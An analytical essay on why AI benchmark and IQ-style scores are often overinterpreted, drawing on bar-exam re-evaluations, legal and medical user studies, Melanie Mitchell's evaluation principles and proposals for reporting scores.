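The article in 凤凰网 is more careful than its headline. It notes that a Mensa-style test can't measure a model's factual reliability, its use of tools or its usefulness in a real job. A more accurate headline would be that Tracking AI converts GPT-5.6's score on one set of unpublished puzzles to an IQ of 136.

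### From the bar exam to legal work

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States, with a score in the top 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 points for multiple-choice questions and 140 for written answers.

GPT-4's reported top-10-percent ranking on the bar exam apparently came from a percentile table for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most of them had already failed in July, so they were a weak comparison group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) used the same score to estimate GPT-4's percentile against stronger groups.

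| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July test takers | 68th | 48th |
| All first-time test takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 48th | 15th |

The last two rows differ only because the last row excludes people who failed. If 27 percent of first-time takers fail, the 62nd percentile among all first-time takers is about the 48th among those who pass, since (62 − 27)/(100 − 27) ≈ 0.48. Those who pass are the relevant group for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and among them GPT-4 was about average overall but poor at writing.

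Even a correct percentile wouldn't show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Martínez points out that the exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that practicing law doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Human test takers also have to work from memory, while GPT-4 had learned from so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

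*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, which had passed the bar exam, had a hallucination rate of 58 percent on questions about federal court cases. The paper also points out that the exam doesn't test how a model handles questions from people without a lawyer, who often don't know the legal terms for their problem and may start from a popular misconception. A model can accept that misconception and build on it.

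*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) lists GPT-4's bar exam result among the evidence that led a public defenders' office to explore language models. The office tested NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, before relying on it. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to the tool, and 66 percent of the answers had problems, including invented citations and a failure to deal with the details of the law.

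Sühr and colleagues argue that testing models on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They cite three lawyers sanctioned by a federal judge in Wyoming for citing cases that AI had made up. But the exam score probably wasn't the cause. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they hadn't known that AI could invent material, or had thought it was something like a legal database. They seem to have thought of the chatbot more as a search engine than as a colleague.

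*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, whose database has 2,334 court cases with AI-invented material. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he largely credits to better models. He doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, though the database can only include cases in which someone noticed the error.

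The best evidence that AI can help with legal work comes from testing it on that work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases from Los Angeles in which the court had ruled for the creditor by default. They checked whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as proof of who owned the debt. Students with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. The result applies to one well-defined task, but a court could rely on it more than on any exam score.

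### From medical exams to patients

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study of whether this knowledge helps people who need it. The 1,298 participants read medical scenarios and had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used one of three models, including GPT-4o, and the control group used any source they liked.

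On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. The researchers attribute the gap to how people and models interacted. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted this gap. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

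Medical students got much more from AI in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. The two studies used different cases, so their results aren't directly comparable, but medical students are presumably better at describing symptoms to a model and judging its answer.

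A better diagnosis on paper doesn't always make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of an AI tool with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The tool was safe, and the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that it improved clinicians' notes and recommendations. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

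A model that passes the medical exam may provide no benefit to the public, a large benefit to students and an uncertain one to patients. A useful claim specifies the user and the outcome as well as the model.

### From one failure to general incapacity

People also underestimate models by treating one failure as a sign of general weakness. In about 2021, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. She said such machines couldn't seem to transfer their brilliance to anything else. Asked whether this is still true in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell answers that the program was built for one game, while language models have trained on so much that it's unclear what "transfer" would mean for them.

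People may draw the same inference from visual puzzles. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, from late 2025, notes that no model could do well on ARC, a benchmark of coloured grids, when given the grids as images. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5 percent on such puzzles when given each grid as a table of numbers. Someone who saw only the image results might have concluded that AI couldn't reason abstractly, when much of the difficulty was in reading the pictures.

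In 2025, some AI models failed simple visual puzzles. A person who can't solve such puzzles is unlikely to do original mathematics, but in 2026 an AI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about points in a plane, by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. That model may be better at visual puzzles than the 2025 models, but a forecast of mathematical ability based on the puzzles alone would have been badly wrong.

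In people, a score on one ability predicts a score on another only moderately well. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, someone at the 1st percentile on one would, on average, be at about the 12th percentile on the other, and would have a 9 percent chance of being above average on it. In models, scores on picture puzzles could be much more weakly related to scores on other tests.

Mitchell sums up the pattern with an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. The pattern also limits what we can conclude from a model's success. Mitchell doubts that solving all of Erdős's open problems would give the average person reason to fear for their job, since proofs can settle whether a mathematical answer is right and most work has no such test.

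A fair report of a failure should name the model, the date and the format of the task. For example, models did poorly in late 2025 on ARC puzzles presented as images, but the broader claim that AI can't do abstract reasoning was already doubtful.

### Two students of competitive programming

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that AI models are like a more extreme version of the first student.

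The comparison was meant to explain why models did well on tests but made basic mistakes at work. In Sutskever's example, a model fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Developers choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspects that many base their choices partly on the tests they want their models to do well on. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

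This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that models' benchmark rankings depend partly on how much each model was prepared for them. But Sutskever gave no data on how developers choose their tasks.

If two students get similar results and one practised a hundredth as much, that student is probably more talented. We can conclude this because we know how long each student practised. Outsiders rarely know how much a commercial model was trained on similar tasks, so they can't draw the same conclusion from its score.

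The student comparison also leaves out pretraining. Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever replied only that such people have "it". Patel suggested that pretraining might be like 10,000 hours of free practice. Sutskever doesn't think pretraining has a human counterpart, so the comparison can't show how well a model should generalise after pretraining.

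Calling a model a "crammer" can mislead because a student who spends 10,000 hours on contests has less time to learn anything else, while a developer can train the same model on contests, medicine and law. Narrow practice sometimes damages a model's other skills, but in the transfer experiments it often improved them. It is better to state what is known about the model's training and how it does on tasks unlike those it practised.

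### From "dataset" to "measure of intelligence"

Researchers' own language has encouraged some of these inferences. Sühr and colleagues trace how papers have described benchmarks. The papers introducing MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, called them datasets or databases for testing accuracy. A 2018 paper still presented its collection of language tests as a way to evaluate models on a range of existing tasks.

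MMLU's creators aimed in 2020 to measure the knowledge a model had acquired in pretraining. In 2024, the MMLU-Pro paper described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", although none of their creators had made that claim. In 2025, the BIG-Bench Extra Hard paper similarly described an earlier benchmark as a test of "general reasoning capabilities".

These are a few chosen examples, and Sühr and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of wording appears. The change also wasn't steady. When François Chollet created ARC in 2019, he already proposed that it could measure a human-like form of fluid intelligence, and he designed its puzzles around concepts that people supposedly have from birth.

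A grander description of a benchmark is legitimate if the evidence supports it. MMLU contained the same questions in 2024 as in 2020, and nobody had shown in the meantime that they measured general intelligence. Readers who learn that a model got 90 percent on a set of exam questions can ask which subjects the questions covered, but they're less likely to ask if they hear only that the model scored 90 on a measure of intelligence.

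### Mitchell's case and the defence of shorthand

Mitchell's objection is mainly about method. People readily attribute human qualities to anything that speaks fluent English, so researchers should look harder for other explanations of a good score. Mitchell's six principles for doing this, published in *AI Magazine* in 2026, are that researchers should watch for their own bias towards seeing human qualities, run control experiments, vary the questions, investigate how a model reaches its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures.

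In a well-known control experiment, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reading people's faces to know when to stop. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Mitchell describes an AI system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams even without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

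Performance can exceed competence, as when a student memorises a solution, or fall short of it, as when a student freezes in an exam. Mitchell's group tested for this gap by giving people and three models, including o3, a simpler version of ARC and asking them to state the rule behind each answer. When their answers were correct, people gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time, and the models about 70 percent. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference.

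Mitchell also objects to treating a job as a list of tasks. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training as radiologists because AI would soon do the work better. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI beats doctors on some scan-reading benchmarks. Mitchell attributes this to the job being more open-ended than the benchmarks. Growing demand for scans could also have contributed to the shortage.

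Defenders of human terms can reply that people need short words and that these words often help them predict how a model will perform. Models that developers call "reasoning models" held up better when researchers altered matrix puzzles. A model with a high general score usually does well on benchmarks that didn't contribute to the score. Even Mitchell calls the solution to the unit distance problem creative, because it combined two ideas that nobody had expected to fit together.

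"More capable at reasoning" is a reasonable summary when one model beats another on many kinds of reasoning test. The phrase becomes misleading when readers expect a model's abilities to go together as they do in people, for example that a model that can write a good story can also answer questions about it. Mitchell has found that models sometimes can't, and suggests treating understanding as having several dimensions. People could then keep the everyday word but would have to specify which kind of understanding they tested.

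### The costs of overrating and underrating

People who overrate a model may use it without the checks it needs. A lawyer who does this can face sanctions, and someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may feel better informed but get no more benefit than from a web search. Sühr and colleagues also fear that describing models as having personality or intelligence will help companies shift legal blame onto the models. After a 14-year-old's suicide, the company Character.AI argued in court that its chatbot's outputs were protected speech. The concern is reasonable, but a free-speech defence doesn't depend on test scores.

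The main danger of underrating a model is that a developer or regulator overlooks a harmful ability because the model seems weak in other ways. Developers therefore assess dangerous abilities separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none reaches that level in AI self-improvement.

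IQ scores would have been a poor substitute for OpenAI's risk assessment, which places the models Sol, Terra and Luna in the same category. Sol and Terra scored 136 on Tracking AI's offline test, and Luna scored at least 13 points lower. A rule requiring safeguards only for models that score above 130 would have exempted Luna.

Average scores can also understate how dangerous a model is, because an attacker may need only one success. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol turned 11.5 percent of recent software vulnerabilities into working attacks, which would be a very low score on an exam. If each attempt had an independent 11.5 percent chance of success, an attacker with 20 vulnerabilities would have a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.885²⁰) of at least one working attack.

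In a job where every step has to be right, even rare errors add up, so an employer should look at how often a model fails. A safety assessor should instead look at the best the model can do in many attempts.

### What a sound report of a score includes

Psychologists have detailed professional standards for developing tests and interpreting their results. Sühr and colleagues suggest basing standards for AI tests on these. Existing tools for testing AI mostly standardise how to run a test, not how to show that it is valid. Even a news report could include the five kinds of information in this table.

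| What to report | GPT-4's bar exam (2023) | GPT-5.6's IQ of 136 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical tasks | Unpublished puzzles |
| Conditions | Simulated exam, with disputed grading of the written part | Average of several runs, with puzzles in words or as images |
| Comparison group | February test takers, mostly people who had failed before | Not identified in news reports |
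| Exposure to similar items | Very large amounts of text, probably including legal material | Unknown for similar puzzles |
| Uses the score has been shown to predict | None in legal practice | None |

Reports should include the exact prompt. Martínez found that GPT-4 did better on the multiple-choice part when the prompt included worked examples, while changing how randomly the model chose its words made no significant difference. Reports should also give a margin of error and the number of attempts, and say whether the model could use tools.

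Exposure is the hardest item for outsiders to check. Developers could publish how much of each test format they used in training, even if they kept the data private. Until they do, a report should list exposure as unknown instead of assuming that private questions are entirely new to the model.

The last row needs evidence from outside the test. For the AI assistant in the Los Angeles study, a report could state that it helped law students check seven requirements in debt-collection cases faster and more accurately. The report should add that the students had more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on each case. A trial in the court itself is needed to find out whether the assistant helps under that time pressure.
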